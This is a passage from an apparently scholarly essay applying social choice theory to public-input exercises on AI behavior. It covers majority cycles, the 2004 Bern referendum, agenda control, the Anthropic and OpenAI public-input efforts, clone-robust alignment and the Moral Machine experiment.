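In the medical poll, for example, any two of the three groups form a majority, so each participant belongs to two overlapping majorities. If the developer offers all three responses and commits to adopting the one with the most votes, any of these majorities can get the response it wants by voting together. Each has this power, even though they cannot all succeed if they want different responses. Similarly, any two of three business partners may be able to outvote the third.

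On this account, a vote can give people control without revealing what "the people" want, while a coin flip gives them none because no majority can change how the coin lands. Ingham intends the theory to cover elected officials too. The 2016 article includes a model in which majorities control officials who only redistribute resources, even though some majority would always prefer a different policy.

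A public-input exercise may give participants much less of this control, because most exercises do not bind the developer and survey participants have little opportunity to coordinate. Participants can also choose only among the listed options, so if the developer leaves R off the list, the 66% who prefer it to F cannot get it however they vote.

### Why instability might help the losers

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) that unstable choices are good for democracy because, when majorities overlap and shift, people who lose one vote may hope to win the next. Pluralists, who explain politics by the competition among many groups, had long thought that democracies are more secure when people's loyalties cut across one another, as when members of rival parties belong to the same union or church. Miller observed that such loyalties produce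 essentially the same patterns of preference that cause majority cycles. He suggested that an orderly collective ranking may not be worth pursuing, since unstable choices may help keep the political system stable.

Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, made part of this idea precise. Assume an odd number of voters, none of whom ranks two options as equal. A permanent loser is a voter on the losing side of every possible vote between two options. If there is such a voter, the majority's ranking is the reverse of hers. Her ranking has no cycles, so the majority's has none either. So if the majority's preferences form a cycle, nobody is a permanent loser, and by the same reasoning nobody is a permanent winner.

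In the medical poll, each group wins two of the three possible votes and loses one. The F group wins when the choice is between F and W or between W and R, and loses when it is between F and R. The earlier panel, in which a 60% majority and a 40% minority hold opposite rankings, has no cycle, but its minority loses every vote. The majority's favorite would win from any list that included it, so the result would easily pass a robustness check. Yet the minority has less reason for hope than it would under an unstable result like the medical poll's.

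However, a vote without a cycle can also protect against permanent losers. In the version of the medical poll where W is the Condorcet winner, the F group still wins the vote between W and R, and the R group wins two of its three votes.

Mackie replies that Miller "can't have it both ways". If cycles are so extensive that any minority can eventually win, policy could end up anywhere, including at extremes most people oppose. That would resemble drawing policies at random, and Mackie expects it to cause far more discontent than the hope of winning would relieve. But if cycles are confined to moderate options, as Miller thought they would be when voters plan ahead, minorities far from the center have almost no chance of winning on the same issue.

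Mackie also thinks that democracies can do without the supposed benefit of cycles, because people who lose on one issue can win on another. Majorities can also change without a cycle. Suppose five voters hold positions arranged like the five dots on the face of a die. The middle voter can form a majority with any two of the others, which makes six possible majorities, but Mackie argues that all six would choose the same central policy.

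Mackie's reply is persuasive for questions with a wide range of possible policies, but less so for a short list on which every option is tolerable. In the medical poll, for example, each of the three responses could in turn be the assistant's default without causing a disaster.

But the losers benefit in the way Miller describes only if they get another vote. A developer that polls people once and keeps the result indefinitely makes the R group permanent losers in practice, even though preferences form a cycle. To claim this benefit, the developer would have to reopen the question on a schedule announced in advance, with participants free to campaign for a different result. It could do this for an assistant that runs on its own computers, but not for a model it has released for anyone to download, because people could keep using the old version.

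### A majority cycle in the canton of Bern

Something close to Ingham's imaginary election took place in Switzerland. On November 28, 2004, voters in the canton of Bern decided how to raise the pay of state employees. Bochsler (2009), in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*, analyzed the result. There were three options, all of which spent the same amount on raises:

- The existing law gave every employee an automatic raise each year.
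- The cantonal parliament proposed to base raises entirely on performance.
- A "people's amendment", proposed by a committee of opponents, would have made half of the money automatic and half dependent on performance.

The ballot asked voters to compare each pair:

| Comparison | Votes for the first option | Votes for the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's proposal or the existing law | 109,812 (51.6%) | 102,796 (48.4%) |
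| People's amendment or the existing law | 104,144 (49.4%) | 106,832 (50.6%) |
| Parliament's proposal or the people's amendment | 101,586 (48.9%) | 106,063 (51.1%) |

(Bochsler's main table prints the last count as 106,863, but his percentages and municipal totals both require 106,063.)

Majorities preferred parliament's proposal to the existing law, the existing law to the people's amendment, and the people's amendment to parliament's proposal. The ballot paper stated that a reform needed a majority against the existing law, and that the direct comparison between the reforms would count only if both had one. Only parliament's proposal qualified, so it passed.

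Other reasonable arrangements would have produced other winners. Committees and parliaments usually vote between rival amendments first, then between the winner and the existing law. With the same preferences, the people's amendment would have won the first vote and lost the second, leaving the law unchanged. If the canton had already decided to replace the old law and asked only which reform to adopt, the people's amendment would have won.

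Voters need not have been confused to produce this result, although newspapers took it as proof that they were. Bochsler had no individual ballots, so he looked at the results in the 389 municipalities. In 354 of them, with 89% of the electorate, the local majorities ranked the options without a cycle, but the combined votes of those 354 municipalities still formed a cycle. Confusion may still have played some part.

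Bochsler suspects strategic voting instead. The people's amendment was a compromise, yet the right-wing parties that supported parliament's proposal told their voters to rank it last. They objected to automatic raises, but that objection should have counted even more heavily against the existing law. If 1,345 voters had switched from the existing law to the amendment when comparing the two, the amendment would have beaten both rivals. Bochsler acknowledges that some people may have sincerely thought a mixed system would be worse than either pure one.

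If we take the votes at face value, anyone who ties legitimacy to majority preference has no option to recommend. Even keeping the old law would not have been neutral, because 51.6% had voted to replace it with parliament's proposal. A proceduralist can say that parliament's proposal became law legitimately because every vote counted equally, voters could read the rule before they answered, and nobody chose the rule after seeing which result it would produce.

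Epistemic proceduralists have weaker grounds for defending the result. The margins were between about one and three percentage points, turnout was 32.8%, and some votes may have been strategic, so the result is weak evidence about which pay system was best. Estlund could still defend the result if the procedure does well across many referendums, but one case cannot show whether it does.

The strongest point in Bern's favor is that parliament could not limit the choice to its own proposal and the existing law. In Bern, 10,000 of the roughly 700,000 voters can demand a vote on a new law, and since 1993 opponents have been able to put their own alternative on the ballot. Swiss voters can also propose new laws through popular initiatives, so the losing side can raise a question again.

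### When the list itself is unfair

Few public-input exercises on AI behavior offer comparable rights. Suppose a developer leaves refusals out of the medical poll because they drive customers away. The developer announces its counting rule in advance, gives everyone an equal vote and reports the result honestly. F wins, but the 66% who would have preferred a refusal had no way to say so.

Proceduralists do not have to defend this result. They hold that a fair process makes a decision legitimate, and writing the list is part of the process. The team that lost the knockout tournament could complain if a rival had arranged the draw. But equal votes and a published counting rule do not determine what a fair list would contain. Putting the list itself to a vote raises the same problem, because somebody has to decide which lists people can choose from. A proceduralist therefore cannot judge a public-input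 exercise without knowing who set the options and what chance everyone else had to change them.

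## Who writes the options when the public is asked about AI

The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that democracy requires citizens to have final control of the agenda as well as equal votes, meaning the power to decide which matters they vote on. He imagined that Philip of Macedon, after defeating Athens, let the Athenian assembly keep meeting but barred it from deciding anything about war or foreign policy. The Athenians would still govern themselves on local matters, but they would be Philip's subjects on war and foreign policy.

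Citizens can let a committee write their ballots and still have final control, as long as they can take the job back. The Bern referendum comes close to passing Dahl's test because parliament drafted the main proposal but opponents could put an alternative on the same ballot. A medical poll without the refusal option fails the test if nobody outside the company can restore that option. The developer might object that its users are not citizens and that it never promised them self-government. That objection is fair if the company is doing market research, but not if it presents the result as the public's decision.

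The four views of results that depend on the options offered first differ on whether a process can be fair when the developer bound by the result also writes the options. For Riker, any list of options can produce an arbitrary winner, no matter who writes it, so what matters is whether people can later remove whoever wrote it. Mackie would want everyone to have equal access to the agenda. A deliberative democrat could accept the developer's list if the developer gave good reasons for what it left out. A proceduralist has the most trouble accepting this arrangement, because one side controls part of the process.

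When one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the method is fair even though the cutter creates the options, because the cutter gets the remaining piece and so has an incentive to cut evenly. A developer that writes the options for the public may not have that incentive, since it can offer four responses that all suit its business and then faithfully adopt the winner.

### Steering on purpose and by accident

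Suppose a product manager removes refusals from the medical poll because they drive customers away. Or suppose the staff ask a language model to draft plausible answers for the poll, and the model, trained to be helpful, never drafts a refusal. In both cases, the 66% who prefer refusals to full answers lose their option, but only the product manager removed it deliberately.

The right remedy depends on whether the omission was accidental or deliberate. If it was accidental, the developer can collect more drafts, ask outsiders to review the list or let participants add to it, and it has no reason to resist. If it was deliberate, remedies that the developer controls are unlikely to work, because it can choose friendly reviewers and filter out unwelcome additions, so someone else needs the power to change the list.

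Outsiders often can't tell which case they are looking at because, as Riker stressed, manipulation leaves no trace in the result. Dahl's test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on motive. People who cannot change the options lack final control, even if whoever wrote the options meant well.

A developer can defend leaving out some options, such as one that nobody knows how to build, but a developer that wants to steer the result could use the same reason as an excuse.

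### A constitution written from public statements

In 2023, the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public propose options. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans, chosen to match the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, helped write a "constitution", a list of principles that a language model learns to follow. They used Polis, an online platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own.

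The research team wrote the first 21 statements, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful comments and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements.

Huang and colleagues think the initial statements probably made little difference, because there were so many others and only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. They inferred this from the numbers rather than by repeating the process with different starting statements, and they considered only how often people voted on the initial ones. The initial statements also served as examples and affected what people wrote, since participants in pilots without examples were often confused and proposed statements outside the project's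 scope. It is harder to say whether the examples also drew people toward Anthropic's existing principles.

The filter raises a similar question. The team removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing a model's constitution could not give it the ability to do so. That was a fair reason in 2023, but companies now build AI agents that act on users' behalf, so the public might reasonably want to reconsider the statement.

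The team chose among the remaining statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups based on their votes on all the statements. A statement's score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other that agrees. Strong opposition from either group keeps the score low, which protects a minority group. The cutoff was about 0.723, so a statement supported by 85% of each group would score 0.7225 and just miss.

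Voting on statements separately avoids the vote-splitting that affects plurality rule, since a person can agree with two similar statements. But a statement's score can still depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the software sorts participants into two equal groups, and 86% of each group agrees with a statement. The statement scores 0.74 and gets in. With other statements on the list, the software might have sorted the same people into two equal groups in which 100% of one and 72% of the other agreed. The statement would then score 0.72 and miss the cutoff, although nobody had changed their vote on it.

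The team also chose the length of the constitution. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, partly because they expected training to go more smoothly that way. A popular new idea would therefore have pushed out a less popular one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no correct cutoff. They published the anonymized votes and their code, so anyone can delete the initial statements and see which principles remain.

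A research model that Anthropic trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's constitution, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The effect on products was small. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause from the exercise to train a model that it released.

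### What Anthropic has done since

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which explains why its Claude models should behave in certain ways. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes the models' behavior. The company wrote it internally and did not put it to a public vote. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks outside reviewers for their feedback.

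Anthropic also ran a much larger survey in November and December 2025, asking 51,993 Americans about AI in the first round of a series called the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first, chosen by 48%. Respondents also rated how much each item on a list of 20 possible harms worried them. Job loss came first, at 64%.

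Anthropic's survey let people choose only three hopes but any number of harms, so adding an option would affect the two sets of results differently. Someone who had already chosen three hopes would have to drop one to pick a new one, so a popular addition would lower the figures for existing hopes. Adding a harm would not directly lower the figures for the others. The survey also set a three-choice limit when it asked what would ensure that AI serves humanity, so anyone who wanted all four of these measures had to leave one out: legal liability for AI companies (47%), putting safety before growth (44%), independent watchdogs (29%) and slower development (27%). Anthropic did not report testing other lists.

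Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts. These figures are about trust to make decisions, not to write the options, but they suggest that options written by a neutral author would be easier to defend.

Two newer efforts do not give participants a fixed list of options. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes might inform Claude's constitution. One session discussed how mentors help people keep to their values. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a reminder of its ethical commitments, and misbehavior fell markedly on several internal tests. Open conversation can thus suggest an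 option that nobody would have thought to put on a survey. But Anthropic chose the participants and decides what to do with their ideas.

In the other effort, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asks the public to send in difficult questions about AI and promises to report what it is doing about them. This gives people some influence over what Anthropic has to discuss, but none over what it decides.

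### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the company's 2025 exercise, participants each ranked four chatbot responses to a prompt rather than reviewing the document itself. OpenAI chose prompts related to parts of the Spec on which people might reasonably differ. Hitzig and colleagues explain that a language model first generated different opinions about the ideal answer and then wrote responses to match them. The team picked four responses per prompt at random. Random selection makes it harder to steer a particular vote on purpose, but participants could still only rank answers that the language model had written.

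Participants could not add responses for others to rank. After rating OpenAI's six criteria for a good response, they could write their own, but no other participant saw them. On Polis, by contrast, a statement from one person could win the support of hundreds.

This difference affected the scores that Hitzig and colleagues later computed from the full set of criteria. They multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that OpenAI supplied and 16 people rated would therefore score twice as high as one with the same average rating that only its author had rated. An author may feel strongly about her own criterion and rate it highly, which would raise its score, but she could not find out whether the other 15 people agreed with her.

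To compare participants' rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. A figure like this can also depend on which responses are offered. Suppose participants and the model agree on two of the three pairs among three responses, or 67%. If the organizers add a terrible response that everyone, including the model, ranks last, they agree on five of six pairs, or 83%.

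OpenAI then had a reasoning model and a researcher each propose changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to participants' views. Staff weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and practical limits, then adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. They did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so nobody outside the company confirmed that the changes matched what people had meant.

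OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, but it published no robustness check with other sets of responses. The closest is a follow-up by Hitzig and colleagues, in which 982 people, including 297 newcomers, ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Participants preferred the response that scored higher under the criteria a little over 60% of the time. This shows that the criteria predict opinions about responses that the criteria's writers had not seen. But each new set contained the original winner and two rewritten versions of it, so the follow-up did not retest any of the losing responses.

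Outsiders can run part of the missing check because OpenAI released the data. A menu of four responses contains ten smaller menus of two or three, and an analyst can recount the rankings for each. Some changes in the results would be due to chance, since only about 17 people on average gave their views on each prompt.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Members of the public can send feedback, which OpenAI credits with many changes, but they have no vote. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

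### Deliberative forums with technology companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, an outside organizer, runs deliberative polls of the kind held in New Haven. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll the lab held for Meta. According to Tech Policy Press, two forums together brought 1,500 people from six countries to discuss chatbots and agents.

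The lab's Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents followed in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India, along with six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses. They became more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

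This last finding shows how much an option's wording can matter. A poll that asked only whether agents should handle people's money could have accurately recorded public opposition, while one that offered the same use with an approval step could have accurately recorded support.

Academics and civil society groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. This makes it harder for a sponsor to mislead participants about the options, but it does not let anyone add an option. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab names the groups that checked the materials but not the people who wrote the questions. Its *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says the forum would gather feedback on questions the industry was considering, so the companies supplied the subject even if they did not word the questions. The lab's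 account of the results includes no robustness check. The lab planned a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of subjects.

Another of the lab's polls took its options from Colorado's act on AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the October 2025 event, at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the act's proposals. Voters can remove the legislators who wrote those proposals, so the people who wrote the options were at least subject to Riker's veto. But the options covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI such as chatbots, which shows that elected officials can also leave out important subjects.

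In a recent example from Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how the county should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Residents could reject a recommendation without choosing a rival one, so they had more freedom than someone who must rank four prepared answers.

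### Advice and transferred power

Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to compare how much power such exercises have. Their Democracy Levels framework, which they modeled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, starts with an organization that makes all its own decisions and tracks how much of that power it gives up:

| Level | What the democratic process does | What the organization still controls |
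|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Every decision |
| L1 | Gives advice | When to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answer |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect by default | When and what to ask, and a veto or amendment under rules set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | When and what to ask |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under agreed conditions | The conditions and the subject, which it sets in advance |
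| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold democratic processes | Nothing within the subject it has handed over |

Ovadya and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI as informing the development of a model, which fits L1. OpenAI's exercise also fits L1, because the company could postpone or reject any proposal. So do Anthropic's survey and the Stanford forums, which their sponsors described as a source of feedback. None of these exercises gave participants power over the result. OpenAI says it wants to make its decisions about model behavior more legitimate, but concedes that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy.

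At L1, a badly chosen set of options does limited harm if everyone treats the public's answer as advice. It does more harm if a company describes that advice as a decision, which implies that participants had a power they were never given.

Even when results are binding, as under L3, the developer can still choose the question. If it promised to obey the medical poll but left refusals off the list, every possible result would be one it already accepted. The public has final control, in Dahl's sense, only at L5, when it can also decide what to vote on and how. A developer could improve matters sooner by letting participants add options to an advisory poll. An L1 exercise that does this may reflect public opinion better than an L3 exercise with a fixed list.

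Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend the highest level everywhere. They warn that binding an organization to a poorly made decision can be risky, so they also assess qualities such as whether participants are informed and representative. A robustness check would fit well among these assessments. A developer could reasonably run one before making a result binding, while it can still correct the options.

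### Public authorship as a source of legitimacy

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks that advice cannot solve the problem. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), he praises Anthropic's constitution as serious and unusually sophisticated but argues that it lacks legitimacy because the public did not authorize it. Publishing the document makes the company's intentions transparent without making the company accountable to the people the document affects.

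Abiri calls the underlying problem a "political community deficit". No democratic body has the authority to choose the principles that govern AI behavior, so companies choose them. He proposes a "Public Constitutional AI", in which the public takes part directly in drafting these principles. He leaves open what the institutions should look like, but suggests that public bodies might interpret the principles in particular cases and that regulators might require developers to train their models accordingly.

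Abiri's main evidence that public input would make a difference is Anthropic's own experiment. The public constitution overlapped with the company's by about 50%, which Abiri restates as 50% divergence. He concludes that public input is feasible and yields different principles, and that Anthropic ignored this when it wrote the 2026 constitution.

The comparison needs a baseline, because two groups of 1,000 Americans who started from different statements might also have produced constitutions that overlapped by only half. In that case, the divergence would be weak evidence of a gap between the public and the company. The public model's lower bias is an improvement in quality, but Abiri himself argues that a good document can lack legitimacy. The public also shared authorship with Anthropic and its partner, which wrote the first statements, filtered the contributions and decided how many ideas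 to keep.

Abiri is more persuasive about what the 2026 constitution leaves out. Anthropic says the constitution applies to the general-access Claude models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. The company told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. If the public had written every word of the document but the company still decided which models it covered, the public would be in the position of Dahl's Athenians, who could vote on everything except war.

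Public authorship has to include control over what the document covers. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that might have such control. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments, so the companies that have to follow the result would not write the options. But its organizers would still have to choose what it discussed first, and someone would have to give it power over companies that never agreed to obey it.

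### Control at every stage of development

By the time a developer asks how its assistant should answer medical questions, it has already decided to build an assistant that people will ask about medicine. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that collective input should begin earlier and continue throughout development. They identify a series of decisions on which people affected by a system may have preferences:

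- whether anyone should build an AI system for this purpose at all
- which data the developer collects and how it selects from them
- who labels the data and how the developer settles conflicting labels
- what kind of model it builds, which can affect how explainable the system is and how much energy it uses
- what it trains the model to aim for, such as accuracy, safety, fairness or low cost

They also want people to be able to influence a system's behavior once it is in use. Someone who thinks AI should stay out of medicine could then say so at the first stage, instead of choosing the least bad of three answers at the last stage.

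Letting the public decide at each stage is a serious attempt to meet Dahl's criterion that the public control the agenda, because earlier decisions determine which options can be offered later. But somebody has to write a new set of options at each stage, and separate majorities may make choices that do not fit together. For example, one majority might approve a medical assistant while another rejects the patient data needed to build it. The order of decisions can also affect the result, as the agenda theorems suggest.

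Many of these choices are also technical. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people will often need to deliberate before voting, or that advocacy groups and regulators could represent them. They also say that the people affected by a system should decide democratically how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, so that developers cannot override public input by claiming technical necessity. Their paper uses social choice theory to show where collective decisions arise and how to evaluate methods for making them, but it does not test any of these proposals.

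### Keeping results open to challenge

A less demanding proposal lets a developer write the first list of options but gives the public a continuing right to dispute it. The philosopher Philip Pettit has compared these two kinds of control to an author's power to produce a text and an editor's power to send it back. People who had no part in writing an AI system's rules might still have real control if they could force the developer to revise them.

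Abiri worries that a document as thorough as Anthropic's constitution seems to settle questions that the public should still be debating. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view of its own Spec. It argues that explicit rules give people something definite to criticize, help them tell whether a behavior is intended, and force the company to make changes openly. A detailed text probably does make criticism easier, but Abiri can reply that if the company alone decides whether to respond, people may be able to comment on the text without being able to challenge it.

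A developer that polls the public could promise that if enough people propose a missing option, it will poll that option against the current winner and publish the result. This would test whether the result depends on the options offered, and the people with the most reason to find a weakness would carry out the test. It would catch omissions whether or not they were deliberate, so no one would have to prove a motive.

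In the version of the medical poll where answers with warnings beat both alternatives, challenges in favor of the other two would fail and the decision could stand. In the original poll, every response loses to another, so whichever one was in force could always be successfully challenged. A right to challenge therefore needs a limit, such as one challenge a year, and whoever sets the limit influences which response is in force and for how long. By Dahl's criterion, the public should have the final say over that rule too.

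## What a shift in the result reveals

When a developer lets the public challenge its options, the winner will sometimes change. People who agree on who should write the options can still disagree about what the change means, because a result can shift for at least six reasons. One casts doubt on whether there is a popular will at all. If the shift has one of the other causes, the developer may need to count differently, ask a better question or poll more people.

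| Why the result changed | How a developer could tell | What the change undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Participants have stable preferences that conflict | The full rankings contain a cycle, and the same people give the same rankings later | The claim that a popular will exists |
| The counting rule rewards near-duplicate options | The winner changes although the head-to-head majorities among the original options do not | The counting rule |
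| Participants' own rankings change with the list for no good reason | Random groups that see different lists rank the same options differently, and nobody can explain why | The question asked |
| A new option gives people information or changes what the others mean | Random groups rank the same options differently, and participants can explain why | The question asked |
| Participants answer strategically | They rank the options differently when they have nothing to gain | The counting rule |
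| Chance | The winner also changes when the developer repeats the poll with the same list | The precision of the estimate |

### Stable preferences that conflict

In the original medical poll, deleting W from the ballots changes the plurality winner from F to R, though no participant changed their mind. If the participants gave the same rankings a month later, the developer would know what each of them wants but still could not combine those wishes into a single public preference.

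Instead of looking for a single winner, the developer could use the maximal lottery, which Halpern and colleagues describe. It picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no response has a majority advantage over the lottery on average. In the medical poll, the probabilities would be 34% for F, 32% for W and 34% for R. When one option beats all the others, it gets 100%. The lottery still depends on which options are offered, because without W it would always pick R.

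### Counting rules that reward near-duplicates

Suppose that in a different poll 56% of participants prefer answers with warnings to full answers, 60% prefer answers with warnings to a refusal, and 70% prefer full answers to a refusal. The developer scores each response by its average share of the vote against the others, then adds a second refusal that differs by a few words:

| Response | Average with one refusal | Average with two refusals |
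|---|---|---|
| Answer with warnings | 58% | 58.7% |
| Full answer | 57% | 61.3% |
| Refusal | 35% | 40% |

The full answer now wins because the poll counts its best matchup twice. The answer with warnings still beats every other response head to head, so the public's preferences are as clear as before and only the counting rule is at fault.

The standard method of training models on human ratings resembles a Borda count. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that this method is not robust to near-duplicates, so adding a response almost identical to an existing one can noticeably change the scores.

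Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the problem with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored romance highest. After the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions, a new reward model scored art highest. They warn that this is one constructed case and does not show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

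Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble others. It represents each response as a point in a space and weights it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. In one example, a response has a weight of 37.5%, and adding a near-copy raises the combined weight of the two to only about 42%. They proved that training with these weights is robust to near-duplicates, and in the Paris case the scores hardly changed.

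But the remedy requires someone to decide how to measure similarity, as Halpern and colleagues note. A refusal that includes a poison helpline's number may differ from a plain refusal by only one sentence, yet a frightened user might consider it a different response. A developer whose measure treats the two as copies has made a decision about the options offered.

Switching to another voting rule offers only limited protection. Some rules ignore exact duplicates, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that with four or more options, none of the rules it studies keeps this protection in general if the duplicates are even slightly imperfect. Real responses are rarely exact duplicates, because a few participants will usually see a difference between two refusals.

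### Rankings that change with the list

Recounting the ballots without an option assumes that people's rankings do not depend on which options are listed. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption with the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a heavy man off a bridge would kill him but save several people. Most people think it would be wrong to push him. The philosopher Peter Unger predicted that they would be more willing to do so if the story included additional options. Wiegmann and Meyer tested this prediction in *When killing the heavy man seems right*.

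*Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports a test of lay people and expert moral philosophers. Adding irrelevant options raised the ratings for pushing the man, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the lay people. A higher rating does not always change which option a person ranks first. Still, the finding gives a developer reason to doubt that polling experts would solve the problem.

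A recount cannot show whether the list of options affected the result, because everyone who voted saw the same list. To find out, the developer has to show different lists to randomly chosen groups and compare how they rank the options the lists share. If the rankings differ and nobody can explain why, the developer knows that the list affects the answers, but not which list brings out what people really think. People may not yet have settled preferences on the subject that could be combined into a popular will.

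### Options that change what the others mean

People sometimes have a good reason to rank options differently when the list changes. In Arrow's example, a woman prefers disarmament to cold war only if hot war is impossible, since disarmament would otherwise mean surrender. Mackie uses her case to argue that a rational person can violate contraction consistency. Dowding agrees that she is rational but denies that she violates it, because removing hot war changes what disarmament means. Her two-option list is therefore not the three-option list with one item removed.

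Dowding thinks we need to assume that people are consistent to understand them. When someone seems inconsistent, we therefore look for a new meaning that an option has taken on. He contrasts the woman with a person whose ranking depends on the day of the week for no apparent reason, and whose choices nobody could explain, including that person. A developer could likewise ask participants to explain why their rankings differ from one list to another.

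New information can have a similar effect. In Dowding's version, the woman might come to believe that the enemy would disarm too, and then rank disarmament first even though hot war is still possible. A new option can itself provide information. Suppose the developer adds a response in which the assistant answers the medical question and offers to connect the user to a pharmacist. Participants who did not know the assistant could do this may then see a plain refusal as withholding help and rank it lower.

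In such a case the developer should give more weight to the answers of participants who saw the longer list, because they knew more about what the assistant could do. The earlier poll recorded people's answers accurately, but its question left out something they needed to know.

### An option to treat people equally

Research on self-driving cars gives an example of how much one missing option can matter. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Its online game showed users a series of 13 accidents in which a car could not save everyone. For each accident, users chose between two outcomes, one if the car swerved and one if it stayed on course. The accidents varied in nine ways, including how many people were at risk, their age, gender and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing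 legally.

Users strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Awad and colleagues warned that policymakers who gave children no special status should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrificed a child.

But users could not say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered by randomly assigning people in the United States and Britain to one of two surveys. In the first, 1,129 people had to say which of two groups a car should save, and 87.7% chose women over men. In the second, 1,223 people could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and 97.9% did so for men and women.

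A person who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third would give both answers, so these figures do not show that anyone was inconsistent. If most people think this way, equal treatment is a Condorcet winner that the shorter list left out, and there is no cycle. The extra option may also have changed what the others meant. Saving women may be a way to break a tie when people must choose between men and women, but it means endorsing a car that discriminates when equal treatment is available. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each person saw only one of the surveys. Under either explanation, the forced choice is at fault, not the public's preferences or the counting rule.

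In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's study, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the first two options mentioned killing, but the option to treat people equally did not. They argued that this option could just as accurately have said that the car would kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this by asking 843 Americans about a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%) and social status (84.7%). But on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, and 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law. Some of the drop may be due to differences between the participants, because the two studies recruited from different online panels.

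The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who had adjusted sliders after making their 13 decisions. A user could put a slider in the middle to value two groups equally. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but users still clearly favored the young. In Bigman and Gray's first study, by contrast, about 80% wanted a car to treat children and elderly people equally. The sliders may have pulled people toward their earlier answers, because each one started at an estimate based on those answers. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, though not necessarily the one for age.

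Both methods suggest that people do not want cars to discriminate by gender or social status, even though forced choices can make it look as if they do. The answer on age still depends on how researchers ask the question.

### Strategic answers

Suppose the developer in the original medical poll announces a plurality vote on all three responses, and an early count shows F slightly ahead. The W group prefers R to F, so its members vote for R, which wins 66% to 34%. The developer then checks the result by removing R and holding the vote again. This time the W group votes for W, and F wins 67% to 33%.

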